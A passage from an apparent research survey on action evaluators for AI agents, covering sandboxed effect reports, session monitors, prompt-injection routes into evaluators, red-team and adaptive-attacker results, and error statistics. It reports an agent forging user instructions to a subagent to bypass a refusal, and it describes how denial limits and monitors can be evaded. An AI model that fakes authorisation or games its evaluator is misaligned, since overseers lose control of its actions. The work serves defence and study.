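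### Two commands that auto mode allowed

Wu and colleagues describe two cases in which the agent ran exactly the command the user had requested. In the first, the user asked it to deploy a project by running a compiled tool. The tool copied the files as expected but also replaced the contents of a source file with a comment. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed the deleted line and the file shrinking from 29 bytes to 11, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then deployed the project by copying the files itself.

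In the second case, the user asked the agent to migrate a database with "make migrate", a command that also drops three tables. Auto mode allowed this command too. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. After the command was blocked, the agent made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

The user had authorised both commands by name, and the damage was apparent only from their effects, so an evaluator that just compared the commands with the request would have had good reason to approve them.

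### Time and money

The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the effects report. The sandbox added about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. A SABER task involves about ten checks, which take roughly 40 seconds in total. Model fees were $0.019 per task, compared with $0.017 for the same approver without the report and $0.006 with no approval. Most of the cost therefore comes from consulting a language model at every step, and the sandbox run adds little.

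### Harmless steps that add up to harm

A trial run of one command can't detect a problem that comes from a sequence of commands. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent reads customer records, saves them to a working file and emails the result through an outside service. Each step seems reasonable, but the email contains the raw customer data.

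Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded 357 sessions and tested monitors on 72 of them. A language model that judged each step alone flagged 52.6% of the sessions with a violation and 38.2% of the safe ones. Also giving it the last three actions raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%. Their own monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. It then looks up how often past sessions of the same type went on to a violation after reaching that state. This monitor flagged 94.7% of the violating sessions and 11.8% of the safe ones.

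The monitor may have achieved that result by learning little more than which types of task are risky. Of the 200 sessions about communication or data handling, 180 counted as violations, compared with six of the 157 about system administration or debugging. Flagging every communication and data-handling session and nothing else would catch 96.8% of the violations, with a false-alarm rate of 11.7%. The labels are also crude because they depend mostly on which tools the agent used. If an agent reads sensitive data and then sends an email, the email can count as a leak even if the agent removed the sensitive parts.

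Another approach is to track where information came from. In an example from *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads an error log containing a secret key, summarises it and prepares a message to colleagues. Cordon records that the summary came from the log, even if the key no longer appears word for word, and holds the message back until it has checked the whole chain from log to message. It stopped all 45 harmful workflows in a test, while adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14. *AgentTrust* more simply looks for seven known sequences, such as data theft or the installation of a persistent program, and can't recognise any others.

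### DreamGuard

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to predict an action's risk without running it. A language model first converts the request, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A recurrent network carries a summary of the session from step to step and predicts how that summary would change if the action ran. DreamGuard then calculates two scores between 0 and 1 from the predicted summary. The immediate score, h, estimates whether the action would itself cause harm, and the accumulated score, r, estimates whether the session is heading towards harm.

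During training, the target for r is 1 at the harmful step and the step before it, about 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 any earlier. Because early signs of risk are weak, DreamGuard smooths r in two ways. It keeps a running average of all the scores so far, r₁, and an average of the last few, r₂. It then combines them with h:

S = 1 − (1 − w₁h)(1 − w₂r₁)(1 − w₃r₂)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ come from calibration, and S is high if any of the three terms is high. The decision rule is:

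- block the action if h reaches the blocking threshold
- otherwise, hold it if S reaches the holding threshold
- otherwise, let it pass

Both blocking and holding stop the action, but a hold means the evidence is weaker or has built up over time. Lin and colleagues set the holding threshold by finding the highest S in each of a set of safe sessions, then choosing a value that only a fixed share of those sessions, α, would reach.

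| Test set | Unsafe sessions flagged (%) | Safe sessions flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3 | 3.7 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9 | 29.4 |
| ASB | 74.2 | 13.6 |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2 | 9.8 |

Each check took 25 milliseconds on average. Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated DreamGuard on other SafetyDrift sessions, which probably explains why it did best there. The rates on that test are all multiples of 1/27, so the test set probably had only 27 unsafe and 27 safe sessions. A flag also counts as a success even if it comes after the harmful step.

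The prediction itself seems to help. When the researchers scored the current state instead of the predicted one, the false alarm rate on ASSE-Security rose from 9.8% to 25.4%.

The researchers also ran DreamGuard alongside a working agent, GPT-5.1, on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases. The agent handled 35 of the unsafe cases safely with DreamGuard, 32 with TS-Guard and nine with no guard, so DreamGuard's lead over TS-Guard was small. The agent completed 47 of the harmless tasks with either guard and 49 without one. For this test, the researchers set α to 0.6, a level at which DreamGuard would have raised an alarm in about 60% of the safe calibration sessions. So few harmless tasks failed that the calibration sessions must have been a poor guide to the new ones, and a developer would need to recalibrate on sessions from their own agent.

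DreamGuard predicts a list of numbers, so it can't tell the agent or a user which file would change. Caper's report can.

### Clicks and keystrokes

Some agents operate a computer through its screen. To predict the effect of an action such as a click at a given position, a guard needs to know what is there. The guards in *OSGuard* therefore receive a screenshot and an accessibility tree, a structured description of the buttons, fields and other elements on the screen. The benchmark has 324 actions that people labelled as allowed, unrelated or unsafe.

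The best guard, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% of the actions correctly and identified about 70% of the unsafe ones. It made no errors on 49 actions from ordinary tasks. Another 58 actions came from tasks in which the researchers had changed the state of the computer to create a hazard. For example, the user asks the agent to export a spreadsheet, but a file with the default name already exists, so saving the export would overwrite it. The guard labelled 50.0% of these 58 actions correctly, which is lower than the 53% it would have scored by answering "allowed" every time.

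The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 carry out 45 complete tasks with such hazards. It finished all of them but caused damage in 17. With Gemini as a guard, it caused damage in 15. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. But a screenshot shows only the current state, so a guard still has to predict what a click will change.

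### Looking up one important fact

Often a single fact is enough to predict what an action will do, and the harness can look it up easily. Claude Code's classifier now receives the repository's status, which shows whether "git reset --hard" would destroy any work. Knowing whether a push goes to a public, private or trusted destination also helps the classifier tell a routine push from a leak.

These additions seem to have helped. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it this kind of context. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic also added rules on data handling, so the extra context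 may not account for the whole improvement.

The same method would work for payments. Before an agent pays Harlow Printing, the harness could check whether someone has already paid the invoice, because a second payment would have the same text as the first. But developers have to know in advance which facts to look up.

### What a prediction can't cover

*ShellVis* (2026), a tool for testing shell scripts, can simulate changes to files accurately. Network requests, changes to running programs and print jobs are harder to simulate. For these, it suggests stopping the script and letting the user either approve the effect or type in the reply they expect. Typing in a reply lets the script continue, but the accuracy of the test then depends on how closely that reply matches the real one.

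A sandbox can't safely test a real payment to Harlow. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) rules out running an action early if it immediately sends an email or charges a card, because running it again can't undo the first attempt. A payment service that can hold a transfer as a draft avoids this problem. Caper blocks network access, and Wu and colleagues suggest that a real deployment could send requests to a substitute server that records them and returns placeholder answers. A program that needs a real answer may then fail or behave differently.

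A trial run misses effects that occur after it ends. If a command schedules a program for next week, the effects report will show the new schedule entry but not what the program does. Wu and colleagues also warn that a malicious program could detect the sandbox and wait, or split the damage across several harmless-looking commands. Neither of their benchmarks includes an attacker who adapts to Caper in these ways. *SafePred* (2026), which uses a language model to predict consequences, notes that existing benchmarks mostly cover immediate violations. This makes it hard to measure how well any guard anticipates delayed harm.

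A prediction also holds only for the state in which the system made it. *TomasuLLM* (2026), a system that runs agents' actions early to save time, reuses a result only after checking that everything the action read is still current. Caper largely avoids the problem for local files because it keeps the trial run's result instead of running the command again. A looked-up fact or a DreamGuard score has no such protection if a colleague edits the files before the command runs.

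## How adversarial inputs mislead evaluators

Most of the error rates so far come from tests in which nobody tried to deceive the evaluator. Hostile text may mislead an evaluator that reads it. It may also mislead the agent into proposing a harmful action, which an evaluator that never reads the text may then approve.

### Where hostile text can enter

Hostile text can reach an evaluator through tool outputs, tool descriptions, the agent's own explanations, and the arguments of the proposed call.

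Tool outputs are the input most exposed to attackers, because anyone who can email the user, comment on a web page or issue an invoice can put text in front of the agent. An evaluator that reads the same outputs reads that text too. Attackers don't need to pick a particular victim. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the report released with the model, Anthropic points out that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it.

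An agent's explanation can make an attacker's false claim more convincing. Suppose a note on an invoice falsely states that the supplier has changed banks. An agent that relies on the note may write "the supplier has updated its account" next to the proposed payment. The evaluator then treats the claim as the agent's own finding, because nothing shows that an outsider wrote it.

Evaluators can also be misled without an attacker. An agent trying to finish its task may claim permission it doesn't have. In one case from Anthropic's internal monitoring, a subagent refused to post a code review without a direct order from the user, so Fable 5.1 started a second subagent and wrote its instructions as if they came from the user. Such workarounds appeared in less than 0.01% of monitored responses, but an evaluator that accepts the agent's account of what the user said has no protection against them.

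A tool's description comes from the tool's supplier, which may be an outside company. If a payment tool sends transfers immediately but is described as only drafting them, both the agent and the evaluator will misjudge the call.

Hostile text is hardest to keep out of a tool call's arguments, because an evaluator can't judge the call without reading them. An agent may copy a sentence from an invoice into a payment's reference field, or a comment from a web page into a script. The evaluator then reads the copied text even if it receives no tool outputs. The user's messages can also contain hostile text if the user pastes in an email from someone else.

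### When the attack misleads only the agent

If the attacker misleads the agent and the evaluator never reads the hostile text, the evaluator can judge only the resulting action, which is sometimes enough. In an example from Anthropic, a file tells the agent to send a project's stored credentials to an outside address. The classifier doesn't need to read the file, because sending the credentials there conflicts with the user's request, whatever prompted the action.

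This argument is much weaker for the Harlow payment. The user asked for a payment to Harlow, and the amount is correct. If the note on the invoice changes only the account number, nothing in the call looks wrong. An evaluator could catch the change by comparing the number with the supplier register or finding out that it came from a note, but it can't do either with the request and the call alone.

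An evaluator's success against one kind of attack may be weak evidence that it will catch another. Claude Code's classifier did well on synthetic data-exfiltration attempts, but such attempts are often suspicious in themselves, and a wrong value inside an authorised action is harder to detect.

### Why the agent and the evaluator may share weaknesses

An attack on the whole system succeeds only if the agent proposes the harmful action and the evaluator then approves it:

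attack success rate = P(agent proposes it) × P(evaluator approves it, given that the agent proposed it)

Suppose an attack misleads the agent 10% of the time, and the evaluator misses 10% of harmful actions on average. If the two failures are independent, the attack succeeds 1% of the time. But attacks that mislead the agent are not a random sample of harmful inputs. If the same text also misleads the evaluator, the evaluator could miss nearly all of the resulting actions, and the attack could succeed almost 10% of the time.

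An input that misleads an agent may also mislead its evaluator. The classifier in Claude Code is a Claude model, and the reviewer in Codex is a second Codex agent, so in each product the agent and its evaluator come from the same developer and probably had similar training. Attacks also carry over from one model to another. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, built a benchmark from 1,804 attacks that worked well across several models. In another test, attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 worked on four newer Claude models, though only in 0.28% to 6.04% of attempts.

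These results concern agents, which have different instructions from evaluators. Trębacz and colleagues argue that separating the roles helps, because training rewards the main agent for completing the task, so it may treat an approval requirement as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only decides whether the action should run. This is a good reason to use a separate evaluator, but different instructions don't remove weaknesses in the underlying model. An evaluator from a different company might share fewer of the agent's weaknesses, although the Gray Swan attacks suggest that it would still share some.

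### Withholding text from the evaluator

The simplest way to stop hostile text from misleading an evaluator is to leave it out of the evaluator's input. Claude Code removes from its classifier's input all tool outputs, the agent's explanations, and the short description the agent attaches to a call. Anthropic calls the removal of tool outputs the classifier's primary defence against prompt injection.

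Anthropic tested this choice by also giving the classifier the agent's messages and the tool outputs. The classifier then did worse on the set of real overeager actions. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to influence the verdict with its own account of events.

The ablation gives only limited support to the security argument, because Anthropic doesn't publish the size of the drop and the test set contains just 52 actions, none chosen to test injection. Still, the result suggests that extra context can make a classifier less accurate even when nobody has planted anything in that context.

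*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (November 2026) found that skills containing nothing malicious made agents more likely to carry out harmful requests. A skill is a set of reusable instructions for a procedure, such as uploading a file or completing a purchase. The study's evaluator did not receive the skills. The table shows how often the agent, Qwen3-30B, took at least one unsafe action when the request was harmful, and how the evaluator affected its accuracy on harmless tasks.

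| Benchmark | Unsafe runs, skills only | Unsafe runs, skills and evaluator | Harmless tasks completed, skills only | Harmless tasks completed, skills and evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench (household tasks) | 86.7% | 44.0% | 70.3% | 67.6% |
| AgentHarm | 30.7% | 6.9% | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| LPS-Bench (computer tasks) | 66.2% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 52.3% |

The evaluator reduced unsafe runs by 23.8 to 46.2 percentage points, though 44.0% of runs on SafeAgentBench were still unsafe. It also removed most of the extra risk from the skills. Adding skills raised the share of unsafe runs by 7.9 to 15.4 points without the evaluator and by 0 to 5.3 points with it. These results fit the idea that an evaluator is harder to mislead with text it doesn't read. However, the requests themselves were harmful and the evaluator could read them, so its task was easier than detecting a hidden instruction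 that accompanies an innocent request.

A classifier that doesn't see tool outputs can't trace where a value, such as a job number, came from. Anthropic accepts this limitation to protect against injection. It can be serious where identifiers matter. In the replay study of permission checkers, models without tool outputs missed most out-of-scope job cancellations, even when they knew the user's rules.

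Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists deciding how much information to give an evaluator among the main problems in building one. An evaluator that sees too little misses details that matter, but adding too much exposes it to injection, raises its cost, slows it down and makes it less accurate on long inputs.

The harness can avoid part of this trade-off by looking up facts itself and passing on only the answers, as Claude Code does with a repository's visibility. For Harlow, the harness could compare the proposed account with the supplier register and tell the evaluator only whether they match, so the evaluator would not need to read any of the invoice. An attacker who could edit the register would still pass this check, but editing the register is much harder than adding a note to an invoice.

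Other designs let the evaluator read hostile text but tell it not to trust that text. *AgentWatcher* (2026) gives its monitor the user's task, the agent's response and the outside content, which is enclosed in markers that label it untrusted. The monitor reasons about the content under a numbered list of rules and quotes any injected instruction it finds. With this evidence, it could trace an account number back to a note. But the markers only identify the untrusted text, and persuasive text might still affect the monitor's reasoning. The rules can also match innocent content. For example, one rule covers text that redirects the user to an outside source, which could describe any invoice with a link to the supplier's payment page.

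### Screening content before the agent reads it

Many systems also inspect content before the agent reads it, because an attack that never misleads the agent doesn't reach the evaluator. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a gate that intercepts each tool result before it enters the agent's context. Several detectors, including text patterns, statistical tests and trained models, check for known types of attack. Depending on the type of attack or the tool, the gate blocks the result, passes it on with a warning label, or puts the suspicious text in quotation marks so that the agent is more likely to treat it as data.

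Blocking and warning suit different tasks. If the gate blocks the Harlow invoice because of one malicious note, the agent can't pay a legitimate bill. A warning leaves the invoice readable, but the outcome then depends on how the agent responds. In Claude Code, a classifier that Anthropic calls a probe scans file contents, web pages and other tool results. If it finds a likely injection, Claude Code warns the agent to keep to what the user asked for.

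Detectors that look for familiar wording have the same weakness as denylists for shell commands. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a check may reject a familiar form of an instruction but let through another with the same meaning. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) avoids this problem by testing what the text does. Its defense gives the tool result to a language model and checks whether the model responds by calling a tool. If the model makes no call, the content goes to the agent. If it does, the system either rejects the content or asks the model to remove the passages that led to the call.

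This test doesn't depend on any particular phrasing, but it detects only text that triggers an action. It can therefore miss a false account number if the agent was already going to make a payment. The test may also remove legitimate instructions, such as requests in an email that the user asked the agent to handle.

The measured benefit of screening varies widely between versions of the safeguards. In a browser test with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts in each environment and let it adapt to the results. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The older safeguards therefore stopped only about one in twenty otherwise successful attacks, while the improved ones stopped more than four in five.

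*Beyond Pattern Matching* cautions that inspecting content can't replace limits on what the tools can do. Such limits hold even if every detector fails. One example is a sandbox. Another is a plan that the system locks before the agent reads any untrusted text, as in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026).

### Repairing the failures that attack tests find

Developers also attack their own evaluators and fix the failures they find. They can retrain a guard model on the failed cases, or change a prompted judge's instructions and inputs. The fix may work only on the cases already found, so developers need new attacks to test it.

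Apollo Research followed this procedure in a two-week pilot on Claude Code's auto mode, after which the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo inserted attacks into real coding sessions and also ran fixed benchmarks and more dynamic tests. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld others.

On the attacks that Apollo held out, the repaired version missed some that the old version had caught. If the old version missed 12 attacks in 100, the new one would catch about half of those (six) but miss about 2% of the other 88 (about two). Total misses would fall to about eight, so the new errors would cancel almost a third of the gain. A developer who retested only the old failures would have overlooked the two new misses.

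Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points. The pilot also seems to have tested mainly whether the classifier could detect harmful actions, so it is weaker evidence on whether hostile text could cause the classifier to approve one.

OpenAI has found failures of that second kind. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated attackers misled Auto-review into approving commands that the user had not approved. They don't say how often this happened or how many attempts it took. Auto-review had refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases involving outside code, stolen secrets and uploaded data. Both results can be correct because the 99.3% is an average over cases written in advance, while the attackers were looking for cases that would work.

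Fixes also become outdated as systems change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends running injection tests automatically after every system change, because a new prompt, filter or tool format can reopen an old weakness. Apollo Research expects to repeat its tests when a developer releases a new version of an evaluator or the agents it supervises become more dangerous.

### The Trajectory Labs test

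The most direct comparison of Claude Code and Codex under attack comes from Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned. It wrote 72 scenarios with hidden instructions in content that the agent would read, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as a leak of sensitive data or a fraudulent payment. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios. Anthropic published the results in August 2026:

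| Agent | Attack success without an evaluator | Attack success with an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% (average) | 0% (auto mode) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% (Auto-review) |

None of the 720 attempts against each of the three Claude models succeeded in auto mode, though this doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. The result is also very weak evidence about the classifier, because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. Without auto mode, the average success rate across the three models was 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had only about two attacks left to stop.

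The Codex result is more informative about the protection around the model. About 137 of 720 attacks succeeded with full access and about 42 with Auto-review, a reduction of 69%. The sandbox may account for some of this reduction, since it is active in Auto-review mode but not with full access.

Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the tested models. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might work better on other Claude models than on GPT-5.6 Sol, so this choice doesn't obviously favour Anthropic. But nobody tuned the attacks on the newer models or on either evaluator, and an attacker who did might have more success. The test also used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in the two companies' browser tools. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the Codex figure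 may already have been out of date.

A browser test by Anthropic better indicates what auto mode contributes, because more of the attacks worked without it. The test used 110 scenarios in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, about 120 of 4,400 attempts against four Claude models succeeded. With auto mode, which combines the probes and the classifier, one attack succeeded. The published figures don't separate the effects of the two layers, and these attacks also came from tests on Opus 4.7. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) relays an outside researcher's later report of a successful attack on auto mode.

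### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed test measures how often a given list of attacks succeeds. An attacker isn't limited to the list and needs only one attack that works. If s(a) is the probability that attack a succeeds and A is the list, then

average of s(a) over A ≤ highest s(a) over all the attacks that the attacker can find

The gap can be very large. A fixed list of attacks also becomes easier over time because developers train new models on similar ones, even if the new models are no better at resisting unfamiliar attacks.

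Anthropic's tests of coding agents measure this gap on the same scenarios. They use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks with search, reinforcement learning and advice from people. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the latest ones, with 200 attempts at each scenario. For the system card, Gray Swan also made a stronger version by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. All the models in the table used extended reasoning.

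| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes | Reduction from probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% |

When a stronger attacker replaced an older one, the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same scenarios. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, which has different scenarios, a single attack on Opus 5 succeeded 0.4% of the time. Opus 5 looked more robust than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but less robust against the stronger one.

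Even an attacker that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can succeed in most scenarios by trying repeatedly. The older attacker succeeded in only 2.68% of its attempts on Opus 5, but at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios. The stronger attacker succeeded at least once in all 40, even with the probes switched on.

The probes stopped about 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on Opus 5, but only 19% of those on Sonnet 5. The attacks that could mislead Sonnet 5 may also have been the hardest for the probes to detect, in which case the model and the probes would tend to fail on the same attacks rather than independently. Another possible explanation is that Sonnet 5 responds less than Opus 5 does to the warnings that the probes add. The published rates are consistent with either explanation.

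The rates for Fable 5.1 partly reflect the older Claude Opus 4.8, because a separate safeguard passes requests to that model when it detects cybersecurity content. In the test with the stronger attacker, the safeguard redirected about 64% of requests. Attacks succeeded only on redirected requests, and not on any of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard against misuse had therefore made the system more vulnerable to injection, which a test of Fable 5.1 alone would not have shown.

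Anthropic describes these conditions as highly permissive. Shade practised on the test scenarios themselves, whereas a real attacker doesn't know exactly what the target user has asked for or which files the agent will read. Repeated attempts would also increase the chance of detection. But anyone can use Claude Code or Codex and rehearse attacks on a copy, and OpenAI has published Auto-review's source code. The true risk for most users is probably well below 90.93%, but the 2.68% is little reassurance against a determined attacker.

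A low success rate for an adaptive attacker is also hard to interpret. In a test of 14 graphical-interface tasks, the attacker Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1. The model may be very robust on these tasks, or Shade may be weak on them, as its older version turned out to be on coding tasks. StepGuard's large reductions in attack success need even more caution, since they come from standard benchmarks.

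The coding tests cover the model and the probes but not the action classifier, so they don't measure how often a harmful action would have run in auto mode. For Opus 5, a rough estimate is about 1%, which is the 18.21% of attacks that got past the probes multiplied by the classifier's 5.7% miss rate, which Anthropic measured in March on attempts to send data outside. This assumes that the classifier would miss these actions no more often than the ones in the March test, but an attacker who could also practise against the classifier would look for actions that it tends to approve.

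## Error rates over long runs, retries and several evaluators

An evaluator's miss rate describes a single verdict, but an agent may propose thousands of actions in a week and can often try again after a block. The amount of harm that gets through therefore also depends on how often dangerous actions come up and how many attempts the agent gets at each one.

### What the published rates imply for 10,000 actions

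Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. This base rate is an assumption, and the real one will vary with the kind of work. In March, Anthropic reported a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-block rate for Claude Code's classifier. At those rates, the expected numbers are:

| | Blocked | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 8.3 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Acceptable actions | 40 | 9,950 | 9,990 |

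The classifier misses about 1.7 dangerous actions. It blocks about 48 actions in total, and only about one in six of those blocks is correct. This share is the classifier's precision, and it depends heavily on the base rate b:

precision = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

Here m is the miss rate and f is the false-block rate. At the same error rates, about 2% of the classifier's blocks would be correct if one action in 10,000 were dangerous, and about 68% would be correct if 100 in 10,000 were.

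The number of blocks is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator is useful. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, which uses auto mode, include a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But at a 0.4% false-block rate, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. If Gusto's sessions typically send that many actions to the classifier, most of the blocks could be mistakes.

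In a session with 200 harmless actions, the chance of at least one false block is 55%. Anthropic lets the agent continue after a block partly because long tasks would be impractical if every false block ended the session.

### Repeated attempts

If each verdict is independent of the others, the chance that an evaluator misses at least one of k dangerous proposals is

P(at least one miss) = 1 − (1 − m)^k

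If an evaluator has a 17% miss rate and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one harmful proposal is 43% for three such proposals and 84% for ten. The proposals could be different actions in a long job or repeated attempts at the same one.

An evaluator's verdicts on repeated attempts at the same action usually can't be treated as independent. If an evaluator always approves the same 17% of dangerous actions and always blocks the rest, the chance of a miss is still 17% after three attempts, because repeating a blocked action never works. Real evaluators fall between this case and full independence. In the replay study of permission checkers, Claude Code's checker sometimes changed its verdict on a repeated action.

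Repeated attacks on agents can succeed far less often than they would if each attempt were independent. According to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a prompt injection in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. By the 200th attempt, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded at least once, a level that independent attempts would have reached in eight. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found a much smaller gap for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, estimating a 99.6% chance of success within ten independent attempts and 93.6% if the attacker kept sending the same prompt. It had only 24 samples for each condition, so the 93.6% could be anywhere from 82% to 99%.

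The formula can also understate the risk, because an agent that learns why its action was blocked can change its next attempt in a way that makes approval more likely. Trębacz and colleagues monitor Codex for attempts to game its reviewer, and stop a run after repeated denials to make gaming less likely.

Limits on repeated denials work by capping k, the number of attempts. Suppose the system stops an agent after three blocks in a row. If the agent keeps trying a dangerous action, the chance of at least one miss is 43%, compared with 84% for ten attempts, assuming the attempts are independent. But the limit doesn't make any single verdict more accurate. According to OpenAI, any result other than a denial resets the count in Codex, so an agent that does harmless work between attempts could avoid the three-in-a-row limit. Claude Code also stops after 20 blocks in a session, but 20 independent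 attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one miss.

These limits should seldom interrupt harmless work. If false blocks were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 16 million sets of three actions. In practice, false blocks probably cluster, since an agent often responds to a block by trying something similar. Codex users can correct a false block by approving the exact action for one retry. The reviewer considers that approval but can still refuse.

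Claude Code now returns to manual approval when it reaches a limit. A user who has just been told about three blocks may read the next prompt more carefully than the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, because those testers had no such warning.

### How precise the rates are

The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, and its 95% Wilson confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. In the example with ten dangerous actions, the expected number of misses could therefore range from about one to three. The chance of at least one miss in three independent attempts could range from 25% to 65%.

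The false-block rate is more precise because it comes from 10,000 calls. Its interval is about 0.3% to 0.5%, which is probably too narrow because calls from the same session tend to be similar. The true miss rate could be above 30% if Anthropic's 52 cases were easier to detect than average, which the interval for that rate doesn't account for.

Even a test with no successful attacks leaves some uncertainty about the true success rate. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n. Trajectory Labs ran 720 attacks on each Claude model in auto mode and none succeeded, so the upper bound on the success rate for each model is about 0.4%.

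However, the 720 runs consisted of 72 scenarios with ten runs each. If all ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, they would provide no more information than one run, and the bound would be 3/72, or about 4%. A standard formula covers the cases in between:

effective number of runs = n ÷ [1 + (c − 1)ρ]

Here c is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.5, the 720 runs are equivalent to about 131 independent runs, and the bound is 2.3%. Combining the results for the three Claude models wouldn't tighten the bound much, because all three faced the same scenarios. These bounds apply to new scenarios of the same kind, not to scenarios an attacker finds by searching for ones that work.

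### Blocks that come from unusable answers

An evaluator can have a low miss rate without judging actions well. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with AuthorizationPairs, a benchmark of 50 scenarios with four versions each. Every scenario has one complete operation, such as a refund of a given amount to a given card. The operation and the policy stay the same across the versions, but the evidence of permission changes, making two versions lawful and two forbidden. For example, an employee may have a current delegation to issue refunds in one version and a revoked one in another. An evaluator that always allows or always blocks will get exactly half the versions wrong.

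Three people with security experience labelled all 200 versions independently and all agreed on 186. The researchers kept 40 scenarios for testing, which gave 80 lawful and 80 forbidden inputs. When an evaluator allowed an operation, a local test environment carried it out, and separate checks confirmed the result. Anything else, including an answer the software couldn't read, blocked the operation.

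Jing and colleagues compared several ways of asking the same model for a verdict. In direct review, the model gives only its decision. In structured review, it must also list the policy's requirements, its findings and the supporting evidence in a data format called JSON. A third version uses the structured prompt but restricts the model's output so that it always fits the format. The results from one run with Qwen3.5-9B were:

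| Type of review | Forbidden operations carried out (of 80) | Lawful operations completed (of 80) | Unusable answers (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 | 60 | 0 |
| Structured | 0 | 10 | 125 |
| Structured, with the format enforced | 0 | 71 | 0 |

Both structured versions stopped every forbidden operation, so they would score equally on a test that measured only misses. But without the enforced format, the evaluator correctly refused only 22 of the 80 forbidden operations. The other 58 were blocked because the software couldn't read the evaluator's answers. Nearly all the unusable answers had JSON syntax errors.

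The problem persisted in three repeat runs with more random sampling. Structured review produced 117 to 124 unusable answers out of 160 with Qwen3.5-9B and 48 to 50 with the larger Qwen3.5-27B. Enforcing the format removed all of them in every run.

Failing closed was still the right choice, because if the system had allowed operations with unreadable verdicts, those 58 forbidden operations would have gone ahead, a miss rate of at least 72.5%. But a developer should count unusable answers separately from refusals, because they need different repairs. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and includes a note to the agent that a timeout alone doesn't show that the action is unsafe. The distinction also mattered in the replay study, where Claude Opus 5.5 blocked actions mainly by returning no verdict.

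Enforcing the format also changed which lawful operations the evaluator allowed. Compared with direct review in the run above, enforced structured review allowed 13 more lawful operations but blocked two that direct review had allowed. One was a $75 refund by an employee with current delegated authority to approve refunds of up to $100. In the repeated runs with Qwen3.5-9B, the change ranged from 27 lawful operations gained and none lost to three gained and six lost. Under enforced review, up to six forbidden operations were also carried out in a run.

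Of the six repeated comparisons between direct and enforced review, only the gain of 27 was statistically significant after the researchers grouped the versions of each scenario and accounted for multiple comparisons. They grouped the versions because running the same scenarios again doesn't add new ones. They recommend choosing a set of lawful requests in advance and rejecting any change that makes the evaluator block one of them, even if the total improves.

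### Adding a second evaluator

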